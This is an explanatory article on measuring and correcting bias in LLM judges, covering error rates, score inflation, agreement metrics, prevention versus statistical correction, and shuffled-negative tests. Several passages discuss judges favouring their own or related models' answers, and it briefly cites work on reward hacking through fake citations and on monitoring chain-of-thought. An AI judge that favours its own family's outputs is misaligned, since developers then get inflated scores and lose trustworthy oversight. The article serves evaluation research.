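# Bias controls for LLM judges

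## How an LLM judge grades, and how its errors inflate a score

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text, usually text written by another model. Some papers call it an auto-rater or an autograder. Developers use judges to compare models, to decide whether a new version improves on the old one, and to estimate how often a model does something they want or fear. The result is often the percentage of outputs that the judge accepted. If the judge wrongly accepts more outputs than it wrongly rejects, that percentage is too high. Bias controls are the tests and corrections that evaluators use to find out whether this has happened, and by how much.

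### What goes into the prompt and what comes out

Most LLM judges are general-purpose models given a prompt that contains instructions, the standard to apply, the material to grade and the format for the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) prints its prompt in full. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chatbots, and used a model to grade the answers. The prompt gives the judge the user's question and one or two answers, and asks it to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation, then a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read. The verdict is A, B or a tie in a pairwise comparison, and a rating from 1 to 10 in single-answer grading.

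Either format can include a reference answer. On mathematics questions, GPT-4 passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt also contained a solution that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, without seeing the answers it was grading.

Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single ratings can miss small differences, and they may shift when the judge model changes. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also notes that a judge using a scale from 1 to 5 may give most items the same score.

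A judge can also give a yes or no on each property that matters, called a category (papers also use "criterion", "attribute" or "trait"). In the open-source framework that Rao and Callison-Burch describe, the judge marks each category as met, unmet or impossible to assess, and cites its evidence in one or two sentences. A category can also have ordered levels, or unordered options such as "too short" and "too long". *LLM judges on trial*, a post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also includes counts, such as the number of mistakes in a response.

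A judge can give a rationale, meaning written reasoning, with its verdict, but it doesn't have to. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had their judges reply with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". A rationale can come before the verdict, as in the MT-Bench prompts, or after it, but it can affect the verdict only if it comes first. In either position, it may be a rationalisation rather than the actual cause of the verdict.

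### Why judges replaced human raters

Developers turned to LLM judges because human rating is slow and expensive, and the older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, work badly for open-ended questions with many good answers. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports that labelling the feedback five models wrote on 366 faulty student programs took an estimated 200 person-hours. A developer who tests a new model every few weeks can't repeat that much work each time.

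Zheng and colleagues also had evidence that GPT-4 was a tolerable replacement for human judges. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%.

The MT-Bench paper also described three biases of LLM judges that researchers still debate. Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Verbosity bias, or length bias, is a preference for longer answers even when they are no clearer or more accurate. Self-enhancement bias, or self-preference, is a judge's preference for its own answers, though Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine from their data whether it existed.

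### Two error rates

Whatever the cause of a judge's errors, their effect on a yes/no score depends on how often the judge wrongly says yes and how often it wrongly says no. In an invented example, which later sections also use, a model describes each of 200 conversation transcripts. A judge decides whether each description fits its transcript in four categories: goal (what the speaker wanted), method (how the speaker went about it), tone and outcome. For "goal", the judge accepts 160 of the 200 descriptions, so the developer reports a score of 80%.

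Call a description positive if the correct verdict on it is yes, and negative if the correct verdict is no. Two rates then describe the judge:

- The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positives that the judge accepts. Statisticians also call it sensitivity.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negatives that the judge accepts. One minus this rate is the true negative rate, or specificity.

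The 160 acceptances aren't enough to calculate either rate. Measuring the rates requires items whose correct verdict is already known, usually from human labels. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that the two rates don't depend on the mix of positives and negatives, because each is calculated from one group only. This holds as long as the new items are about as hard to judge as the old ones. Jain and colleagues rely on a similar assumption across models and call it a strong one.

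### From error rates to the reported score

Let q be the true share of positives. Positives that the judge accepts make up q × TPR of all items. Negatives make up 1 − q of all items, and the judge accepts a fraction FPR of them, which adds (1 − q) × FPR. Every accepted item belongs to one of these two groups, so the observed pass rate p is their sum:

p = q × TPR + (1 − q) × FPR

Suppose that the judge in the example has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.50, and that two thirds of the descriptions really do get the goal right. Then p = 0.667 × 0.95 + 0.333 × 0.50 = 0.633 + 0.167 = 0.80. In whole descriptions, with rounding:

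| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal is right | 127 | 6 | 133 |
| Goal is wrong | 33 | 34 | 67 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The reported 80% is about 13 percentage points too high, but readers can't detect the error from that score alone. A perfect judge would report 80% if 80% of the descriptions were right, and so would a judge with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0.60 if only half were right.

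*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the classical misclassification relationship and credits Rogan and Gladen (1978) with the estimator that solves it for q. The estimator recovers the true share when both error rates are known. But according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely treat raw judge scores as estimates of quality, without a correction or a confidence interval.

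Rearranging the formula gives p = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × q, which for the example is p = 0.50 + 0.45 × q. A model that got every goal wrong would score 50%, and a flawless one would score 95%. Collot and colleagues point out that the judge multiplies every true difference between two models by the slope, TPR − FPR. If one model is really 20 points better than another, this judge will show a gap of 9 points. A high false positive rate therefore raises the scores of weak models and makes it harder to tell models apart.

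A judge's errors make a score too high when wrongly accepted negatives outnumber wrongly rejected positives, and too low when the reverse is true. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true share of positives at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). In the example, this is 0.50 / 0.55, or about 91%, so the score is too high if the true share is below 91% and too low if it is above.

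Whether a judge errs more by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones has to be measured. Thakur and colleagues tested judges on trivia questions where people almost always agreed about the right verdict. Most judges tended to mark an answer correct when uncertain, but the judges that agreed best with humans tended to err more often by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones.

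The wording of the question also affects how a judge's errors change the score. If the judge is asked to look for faults, each one it misses lowers the reported fault rate and makes the system look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges that check AI agents handling transactions, reports a judge that caught roughly one fault pattern in five. A fault rate near zero from such a judge is almost no guide to how many faults there are.

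Grading more items does not correct this error and only makes the developer more certain of the wrong number. With 200 transcripts, the usual 95% confidence interval around the observed 80% runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%, which excludes the true rate of two thirds. With 20,000 transcripts, it would run from 79.4% to 80.6%.

### Why agreement with humans can look high

The obvious way to check a judge is to have people label some of the items and count how often the judge agrees with them. In the example, the judge agrees on 127 + 34 = 161 of 200 descriptions, or about 80%, even though it accepts half of all wrong descriptions.

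Agreement is an average of the judge's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives, weighted by the number of items in each group. When most items are positives, accuracy on negatives hardly affects it. In a severe case reported by Jain and colleagues, most of the 14 judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback on student programs but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of the valid feedback and rejected 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the human labels on about 91% of items, while a program that accepted everything would agree on 92.5%.

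A judge's rate of agreement with people limits how far its score can be from theirs. If it disagrees on 20% of items, its score is off by 20 points when all the errors go the same way, the most possible, and by nothing when they cancel out. This is why Thakur and colleagues found judges with high percentage agreement whose scores were 10 to 20 points away from the human ones.

One response is to subtract the agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa does this: it is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement follows from how often each side says yes. In the example the judge says yes to 80% of items and the humans to two thirds, so they would agree on 60% by chance, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.50. The program that accepts everything gets a kappa of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed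 kappa for 21 judges, among them leading models of April 2026, and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. (The raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably widens the gap.)

Kappa also changes with the share of positives, so Collot and colleagues instead recommend the plain average of the true positive and true negative rates. This average is 0.725 for the judge in the example and 0.5 for the program that accepts everything.

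Even very high agreement on a chance-corrected measure does not rule out false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) examined significance tests run on judge scores. On rating-scale data, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist stayed high at an agreement of 0.90 for most metrics, and returned to its normal level only above 0.99. A few errors that all favour one system are enough to produce a false finding, and an agreement figure does not show which system the errors favour.

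### Random error and systematic bias

Some of a judge's errors vary from run to run. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict on a repeated item over 95% of the time at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Running the judge several times and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of error.

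Other errors recur, and UK AISI lists some that appear distinct from random noise, such as higher grades for models of the judge's own family, for longer outputs, or for outputs that contain certain keywords. A judge with stable verdicts can still make many such errors. Norman and colleagues found two judges whose verdicts were almost perfectly repeatable but showed a strong position bias.

A majority vote over repeated runs favours the verdict the judge gives most often, whether or not it is right. Voting therefore reduces occasional errors, but it doesn't fix recurring ones and can make them more frequent. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a certain bad description in 30% of independent runs. A majority vote over five runs accepts it only 16% of the time. If the judge accepts the description in 70% of runs, the vote accepts it 84% of the time.

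Using several different judges is a better idea because the other judges can outvote one that has a bias they don't share. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend such panels partly for this reason. But a panel fails when its judges share the bias. The majority verdict of all 14 judges tested by Jain and colleagues rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. To deal with a shared bias, an evaluator has to change how the judge works, or measure its errors on items with known answers and adjust the score.

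## Three views on how to make a judge trustworthy

Researchers who agree that LLM judges make recurring errors disagree about how to handle them. Some want to design bias out of the judge before it grades anything. Others argue that badly designed audits produce many of the reported biases, so every claim of bias needs a baseline. A third group expects some bias to remain whatever the evaluator does, so they estimate its size from human labels and correct the score.

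### Designing bias out

Rao and Callison-Burch argue for prevention when they describe Autorubric, their grading framework. They say remedies for most known failures of LLM judges already exist but are scattered across many papers, so evaluators keep rebuilding them or leave them out. They also have in mind a user who has written a set of categories but has no labelled examples for the task. Without those examples, the user can't measure the judge's error rates and can only improve how the judge works.

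Their main measure is to judge each category in a separate call. If one request covers goal, method, tone and outcome, a judge that has just accepted the goal may be more likely to accept the method. Separate calls prevent this because the judge never sees its other verdicts. Their *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) keeps separate calls as the main method and cites research on human raters going back to 1920. That research found halo effects, in which a rater's impression of one quality influenced their ratings of others. Later studies found related effects in LLM judges.

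With four categories and 200 transcripts, separate calls raise the number of requests from 200 to 800, or to 2,400 with a panel of three judges. Rao and Callison-Burch reply that the bill grows much less than the number of requests, partly because providers can reuse the repeated part of a prompt. They also say that grading by category shows which categories the judge grades unreliably and which requirements a model fails. A joint call that returns one verdict per category also shows both, so the argument for separate calls depends on the halo effect.

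Autorubric counters position bias by shuffling the order of the answer options for each item. In a pairwise comparison, the evaluator can instead run both orders. Shuffling doesn't stop a judge from favouring whatever comes first, but it makes the error random instead of systematic, because no one option or system always gets the benefit.

Two other defaults affect how readily the judge passes an answer. When the prompt includes graded examples, Autorubric balances their verdicts so that the examples do not imply that most answers pass. The judge can also mark a category as impossible to assess, so it does not have to guess when the evidence is missing.

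One measure against self-preference is to use a judge from another model family. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) cites evidence that judges can favour related models, including models trained on the judge's own output. A judge's approval of a related model's answer is therefore not independent confirmation that the answer is good. Another measure is to hide who wrote the answer. Deleting the model's name may not be enough, because a judge might still recognise the style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Mahbub and Feng used synonyms and paraphrases to disguise the author.

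Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that prevention has limits. Autorubric has no specific measure against length bias, and their tests did not support using the same remedies for every judge. A judge can also be perfectly consistent and still grade the wrong thing if the user wrote the categories badly.

### Measuring bias against a baseline

An evaluator should know that the bias exists before adopting a remedy, but showing this is harder than it looks. A judge that prefers its own answer to another model's may simply have written the better answer. Researchers therefore began to count only cases where an independent check had found the judge's answer worse.

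Roytburg and colleagues argue that this still isn't enough. A model tends to give the worse answer on questions that are hard for it, and it is probably also bad at judging answers to those questions. It might therefore pick its own bad answer by chance, or because of some superficial feature, without favouring its own work. They compare the model to a student who can't solve a problem unaided and so guesses when it appears on a multiple-choice exam.

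They solve this with a control group. They define self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model. To measure it, they take a comparison that the judge's answer should lose, replace that answer with another model's answer that should also lose, and run the comparison again. For example, if a judge picked its own inferior answer 40% of the time and the replacement 37% of the time, only the difference of 3 percentage points could count as self-preference, because the judge would make the remaining mistakes whoever wrote the answer.

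The matching is the weak point, because both answers are worse than the same competitor but one may be much worse than the other. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that the judges and the models that supplied the replacements had similar success rates overall. They don't deny that self-preference exists, but they argue that without a control, developers will misjudge which models have the problem and apply remedies to the wrong ones.

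*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) raises a similar objection to tests that check only whether a judge's verdict stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes. Without correct labels, such a test can't distinguish a biased verdict from one that was wrong anyway. The paper therefore measures bias only on items the judge originally got right.

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, extend the demand for a baseline to the whole judge. They argue that a judge is a measuring instrument, which evaluators should test before treating its readings as evidence. The title refers to light sensors, which produce a small current even in darkness. A judge's dark current is how often it picks a winner when both answers are empty or identical. They also recommend measuring how the judge responds to position, surface wording and real quality differences of known size.

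A judge that picks a winner between two equally good answers with different wording may seem to prefer one wording but actually be responding to the order of the answers. The evaluator can check by swapping them. The same text will win again if the judge prefers it, while the other text will win if the judge is responding to position. A stable preference for one wording is a fault only if style is not part of what the judge is supposed to grade.

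Usami and colleagues also give a reason to distrust fixes that only add an instruction. Telling a judge to declare a tie unless one answer is clearly better can reduce false preferences, but it can also hide real differences that are small. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that prompting changes a judge's threshold, not its ability to tell answers apart. In a later revision, they are more cautious about the cause but still test separately for false preferences and missed differences, because a judge can pass one test and fail the other.

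### Estimating the error and correcting the score

Those who favour correction don't need to know why a judge errs. Lee and colleagues start from the judge's two error rates and warn that an apparent improvement between two models may come from the judge's mistakes. They propose using a calibration set, a sample of items graded by both people and the judge. The evaluator uses this set to estimate the true positive and false positive rates, corrects the score, and reports a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels.

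Lee and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection, that an evaluator who has human labels could use them to score the model directly, without a judge. They reply that people can label only a small sample, while a judge can grade a very large one at little cost. If the judge is accurate enough, the corrected score is more precise than a score from the human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, although a judge was on another benchmark.

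In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) propose breaking a judge's error into parts. They object that agreement figures show how often a judge and a person differ, but not whether the differences are noise or a consistent pattern. They fit a statistical model in which each score depends on who graded the answer, which model wrote it and how long it is. Another term measures whether a particular judge gives extra credit to a particular model, such as its own. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible sizes for each effect. The evaluator can also decide in advance how small an effect must be to be ignored.

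This changes the question from whether a judge is biased to whether the bias is large enough to matter. UK AISI, which developed the method, stresses that the same analysis can both assess the judge and compare the models being tested. An evaluator who learns that the judge is stricter than people can rewrite the judge's prompt, or keep it and adjust for the difference. The examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they show how the method works but not how large these biases are in practice.

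Another argument for correction is that nobody has a complete list of biases, and an evaluator can't shuffle away or hide a cue that no one has noticed. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) therefore proposes to adjust the judge's confidence after it has graded, so that it matches how often the judge is right in each of many groups of items. If a judge is 90% confident in its verdicts for one model family but right only 70% of the time, the adjustment lowers its confidence there. The method doesn't require a list of the groups, but its guarantee covers only patterns of error that show up in the information it has about each item.

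### Where the views are compatible

An evaluator can follow all this advice in one project, because most of it applies at different stages. The evaluator sets up separate calls and shuffled orders before the judge gives its verdicts, uses controls to test whether they worked, and then corrects the remaining bias with human labels. Supporters of different views also borrow from one another. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest calibration after grading as a possible answer to length bias, and Dubois and colleagues suggest changing the prompt once the evaluator knows the size of the error.

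Prevention also makes correction more precise. In the running example, the judge's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by only 0.45, so a sampling error of 3 points in the pass rate becomes an error of almost 7 points in the corrected score. If better prompting cut the false positive rate from 0.50 to 0.10 without changing the true positive rate, the same sampling error would become an error of about 3.5 points.

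Some of the remaining disagreement is about what "bias" means. If a judge wrongly accepts bad answers equally often no matter who wrote them, Roytburg and colleagues consider it unreliable but free of self-preference, while Lee and colleagues consider its score biased. Showing that a particular bias is small therefore does not show that the score is accurate.

The views also rely on human judgment to different degrees. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. If the people who label the calibration set overrate long answers, the corrected score will reflect that preference.

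### The disputed questions

Five questions remain in dispute.

1. What does passing a shuffled control prove? A shuffled negative pairs a description with a transcript it wasn't written for. A judge that rejects such pairs is not simply accepting everything. But a model's real mistakes are usually closer to the truth than a description of some other conversation, and the judge may still accept those. The value of the test depends on how closely the mismatched items resemble real errors.

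2. Do judges favour their own output? Both sides accept that judges sometimes choose their own worse answers. They disagree about how often the same judges would choose anyone's worse answer. The choice of control matters here as well. If the replacement answer comes from a related model, the comparison could cancel out a preference for the whole family.

3. Do separate calls grade better than a joint call? The halo effect is a reason to expect so. On the other hand, a judge that sees all the categories together may find it easier to keep them apart, and may need to understand the speaker's goal before it can judge the outcome. Rao and Callison-Burch report that the choice didn't change the main conclusions of their later paper, but those conclusions concerned whether cheaper classifiers can replace LLM judges.

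4. Do position and length still sway judges? *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) argues that stronger judges are less biased but not unbiased, so evaluators should keep randomising the order. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, also reports both biases. It compares the judges' taste for long answers with that of human raters, since people may prefer longer answers too. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) extends the question to models that choose among fixed answers without writing any text.

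5. Can correction replace prevention? Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates are the same on new items as on the calibration set, because the judge and its prompt are the same. Suppose, though, that the judge is too lenient with long answers and a new model writes longer ones. The false positive rate rises, and a correction based on the old rate leaves the score too high. Lee and colleagues discuss letting the error rates depend on features such as length, but the evaluator must then know which features matter. Prevention would avoid the problem if it removed the leniency, but without labels the evaluator can't tell whether it has.

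## How to test a judge with shuffled negatives

Items with known answers usually come from human labellers, but an evaluator can make some without labelling. For example, the evaluator can shuffle the descriptions that a model wrote for 200 transcripts, so that each transcript gets a description of a different conversation. Most of the new pairs are wrong, so a good judge should reject most of them. If it accepts them about as often as the original pairs, its verdicts barely depend on the transcripts, and its score is not a useful measure of how accurate the descriptions are.

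### Building the test

In the running example, the judge accepted 160 of 200 descriptions of the speaker's goal. To test it:

1. Take the 200 real pairs. "Real" means only that the model wrote the description for that transcript. Some of these descriptions are wrong, because the model makes mistakes.
2. Reassign the descriptions so that no transcript keeps its own. A plain random shuffle doesn't guarantee this. On average it leaves one description in place, however long the list is, and it moves all of them only about 37% of the time. A simple alternative is to put the transcripts in random order, give each one the description of the next, and give the last one the description of the first.
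3. Mix the real and shuffled pairs in random order, and remove anything that shows which is which, such as file names, ID numbers or formatting.
4. Use the same judge, prompt and settings that produced the score. A warning that some descriptions are fake would make the judge more suspicious than it was when it graded the model.
5. Put one pair in each request. A judge that sees two descriptions of the same transcript can compare them and pick out the misfit, which is easier than its normal task.
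6. Calculate the share of pairs that the judge accepts in each group, and subtract the shuffled share from the real one.

A mistake at step 3 can ruin the test. In an early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark that measures how sensitive judges are to prompt wording, the correct answer always came first. Most judges got a perfect score, which reflected only the order of the answers. The benchmark now presents every item in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time.

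Shuffling is a good control because each transcript and each description appears once among the real pairs and once among the shuffled pairs. A judge that accepts descriptions because they are long, fluent or confident will therefore accept as many shuffled pairs as real ones. Negatives written specifically for the test may be shorter or clumsier than the real descriptions, and the judge could reject them for that reason.

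Handmade cases can test whether a judge can tell good reasoning from slightly worse reasoning, which shuffling can't do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used an LLM judge to score how readable and complete a model's written reasoning was. To check the judge, the researchers wrote several versions of the reasoning for one chemistry problem and decided in advance what score, or narrow range of scores, each should get. They then improved the judge's prompt until its scores matched. They acknowledge that this approach does not scale to large datasets. Cases used to improve the prompt also can't test it independently, and the researchers moved on to other examples. Similarly, an evaluator who uses shuffled pairs to improve a prompt needs to run the final test on transcripts that played no part in the changes.

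### What the gap shows

Suppose the judge accepts 160 of the 200 real pairs and 30 of the 200 shuffled ones. The acceptance rates are 80% and 15%, a gap of 65 percentage points.

The judge accepted the real description for 160 transcripts, and accepted the borrowed description for at most 30 of those. For at least 130 transcripts, then, it accepted the real description and rejected the borrowed one, so its verdict usually depended on whether the description fitted the conversation. A judge that accepts 80% of descriptions regardless of fit would have got the same score, but its gap would have been close to zero.

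The gap doesn't show that the 80% score is right. To correct the score, the evaluator needs the judge's true and false positive rates, and the test measures neither. Some real descriptions are wrong, so the 80% is not the true positive rate. The false positive rate on the model's own mistakes was 50% in the example, not 15%, because a description of another conversation is usually easier to reject than a plausible mistake about the right one. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both rates from answers already labelled correct or incorrect, and shuffling can't replace those labels.

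*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) uses a similar difference to evaluate judges that check whether documents are still current. It measures "discrimination", the share of faults a judge catches minus its share of false alarms on matched cases. The subtraction keeps a judge from scoring well merely by flagging everything.

The comparison also works when the score is a number instead of a yes or no. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) is an early example that did not involve an LLM judge. It scores written explanations of what individual neurons in an image-recognition network detect. An image generator makes pictures from the explanation, and the score is the probability that a generated picture activates the neuron more than an ordinary control image does, so 0.5 is chance.

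To test the method, Kopf and colleagues took 50 neurons whose correct labels they knew in each of four networks. Correct labels scored 0.98 or 0.99 on average, while random labels averaged between 0.44 and 0.49. The random scores had standard deviations above 0.2 across neurons, so a wrong explanation of a single neuron could still score well by luck. Kopf and colleagues then scored three existing explanation methods, one of which, MILAN, averaged between 0.44 and 0.65 on six networks. A score of 0.6 is not far above what a random explanation gets, but readers might take it for a mediocre explanation if they didn't have the random labels for comparison.

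### How certain the gap is

The gap comes from a limited number of transcripts, so it needs a confidence interval. If r and s are the acceptance rates for real and shuffled pairs, and there are n pairs of each kind, the standard error of the gap is approximately

√[ r(1 − r)/n + s(1 − s)/n ]

In the example, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 58 to 72 points.

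This formula treats the two groups as unrelated, although they share the same transcripts. A bootstrap accounts for this. The evaluator draws 200 transcripts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeps both verdicts for each one and recalculates the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* resamples whole clauses in this way. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, resample whole answers, because errors within one answer are not independent.

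A permutation test checks whether a judge that ignored the match between transcript and description could have produced the gap by luck. For such a judge, the verdicts on a transcript's real and borrowed descriptions could just as easily have been the other way round. The test therefore swaps each transcript's two verdicts with probability one half, recalculates the gap, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of simulated gaps at least as large as the observed one, with one added to both the number of such gaps and the total so that it is never zero. In the example, the simulated gaps would have a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, so a gap of 65 would almost certainly never occur and the p-value would be about 0.0001.

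For yes/no verdicts, McNemar's exact test gives the same answer without simulation. It uses only the cases where two verdicts differ and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used this test to compare an LLM-based citation checker with a rule that calls every citation real. On a first set of 50 citations, the checker was right 96% of the time and the rule 88%, a difference of four citations. Four coin tosses would all land the same way with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, so the checker's lead could easily have been luck. The set contained only six fabrications, so the checker had little room to improve on the rule. In a later comparison, only the checker was right on 57 citations and only the rule was right on 21, and the p-value fell to about 0.00006.

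Shuffling avoids this shortage of negatives. Each of the 200 transcripts can be paired with 199 wrong descriptions, giving nearly 40,000 shuffled pairs. But these pairs all come from the same 200 transcripts, and pairs that share a transcript tend to share its difficulties, so new transcripts are more useful than extra shuffles of old ones. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) had a related problem, because its pool contained almost five answers to each mathematics problem. Counting each problem only once multiplied its upper limits on the error rate by 1.26 to 2.58.

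A small gap can have a tiny p-value. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents make different decisions about people whose names suggest different races or genders. In four sets of hiring decisions, a randomisation test detected a difference between the groups, although the spread of their scores was no wider than random variation would produce. The effect was only 0.16 to 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated calls. A report on a shuffled test should therefore give the acceptance rates and the interval around the gap, as well as the p-value.

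Morla and colleagues also describe a mistake in an earlier draft of their paper. They concluded that the spread across six groups was large after comparing it with the difference between two repeated runs. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are typically about 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers. An evaluator who tests the judge on goal, method, tone and outcome could make the same mistake when comparing its best and worst categories. For four categories, the factor is about 1.8.

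Testing four categories also makes it more likely that at least one p-value will be low by chance. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* uses Holm's correction for its ten main tests. With four tests, the correction compares the lowest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

### When the judge accepts no negatives

A judge that rejects every shuffled pair might still accept some in a larger test. If its true acceptance rate is f, the probability that it accepts none of n independent pairs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200 pairs and no acceptances, the rate could be as high as 1.5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 pairs with no acceptances.

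The bound assumes that the pairs are different. Usami and colleagues used 40 calls to test how judges respond to two empty answers, but every call repeated the same prompt. Those calls show only how a judge responds to that prompt, so putting n = 40 into the formula would not support any conclusion about other prompts.

Kumar and colleagues published a result close to this limit. They asked LLM judges to find errors in text and describe them in their own words. Another language model, the matcher, decided whether each complaint referred to an error that human annotators had marked. If the matcher credited any complaint of roughly the right kind, the judges would appear to find more errors than they did. To test for this, the researchers paired each judge's review with a marked error from a different item. The matcher gave credit in 0 of 298 pairs from FRANK, a collection of news summaries,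 and in 3 of 300 pairs from RAGTruth, a collection of texts that models wrote from source passages. The 3/n bound for FRANK is about 1%, and the observed rate for RAGTruth is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 3%.

They then had Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another family, repeat the matcher's work on real pairs. On RAGTruth, the two models gave credit at nearly the same rates. On FRANK, when the judge had not seen the source article, the matcher gave credit for 96% of the marked errors and Haiku for 75%. When the judge had seen the article, the rates were 91% and 72%. The matcher rejected every mismatched FRANK pair but was about 20 points more generous than Haiku on the real ones. Kumar and colleagues call it "lenient but not credulous". No person checked the decisions, so the matcher may have been too generous or Haiku too strict. Either way, the matcher rejected nearly all shuffled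 pairs even though the two models disagreed widely about real ones.

### Accidental matches

Some shuffled pairs are correct by accident. If two callers both wanted a refund, a description of the first caller's goal also fits the second, and the judge is right to accept it. The acceptance rate for shuffled pairs then makes the judge look worse than it is.

How often a shuffled description matches by accident depends on the category. If a description only names one of several options, the chance that two random transcripts share an option is roughly the sum of the squares of each option's share. If half the conversations have a neutral tone, a quarter are friendly and a quarter are irritated, a perfect judge would accept 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or about 38%, of the shuffled tone labels. It would accept far fewer shuffled descriptions of the speaker's goal if the goals were varied and specific.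 Each category therefore needs its own baseline, because a shuffled acceptance rate of 15% could be too high for goals but lower than an accurate judge could produce for tone.

Lee, Lee and colleagues found both situations in a test of an acceptance rule, which did not use an LLM judge. Their system, PriceCheck, decides which of a model's answers are reliable enough to show to users. In one of its checks, a model writes reasoning that would lead to the proposed answer, and another model works out an answer from that reasoning. The system makes three attempts, and the most lenient version of the rule accepts the proposed answer if at least one attempt produces it. To test whether these agreements were specific to each problem, the researchers randomly reassigned the saved answers to other problems 1,000 times and applied the rule again.

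On mathematics problems, the rule accepted between 73% and 77% of the answers before the reassignment, depending on which of five models had written them. Afterward it accepted about 1%, and at most 3.4% in any trial. On multiple-choice questions, it accepted 41.4% before the reassignment and 23.4% after. Chance matches are more common on multiple-choice questions because many of them share an answer, such as B, while mathematics problems rarely share a numerical answer. More than half of the original acceptance rate on multiple-choice questions could therefore have come from chance agreement.

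Running 1,000 shuffles was practical because the rule only compares saved answers. With an LLM judge, each new shuffle of the running example would require another 200 calls, so most evaluators will run only one or a few.

Moving every item may not break every match. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) studied AI agents that keep records of which other agents are worth consulting. As a control, the researchers shuffled each agent's records about the others but left its record about itself in place. After the shuffle, 47 of the 144 records about agents with useful evidence were still attached to an agent with evidence. Of these, 24 were unmoved records and 23 had moved from one evidence holder to another. The paper suggests a follow-up in which every such record has to move to an agent without evidence. An evaluator with rough labels for the transcripts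 can do something similar by giving a transcript labelled "refund" only descriptions of callers who wanted something else.

The opposite problem is a mismatch that is too obvious. If a description says that Maria wanted to change her flight and the transcript is a conversation with Tom about a broken washing machine, the judge can reject the pair from the name or topic alone. Replacing names with "the speaker" removes one clue. Shuffling within a topic removes more, because each airline transcript then gets a description of another airline conversation, and the judge has to distinguish a request for a seat upgrade from a request for a new date.

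Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026), in *Little Brains, Big Feats*, used the easiest kind of mismatch to choose reliable judges for a test of small language models that answer questions from documents. Each negative combined a question, an answer, a reference answer and a document, each from a different dataset. The datasets had little in common, and the researchers describe the results as "clearly incorrect". A judge that fails such a test is unusable, but passing is little evidence of how it handles an answer on the right subject.

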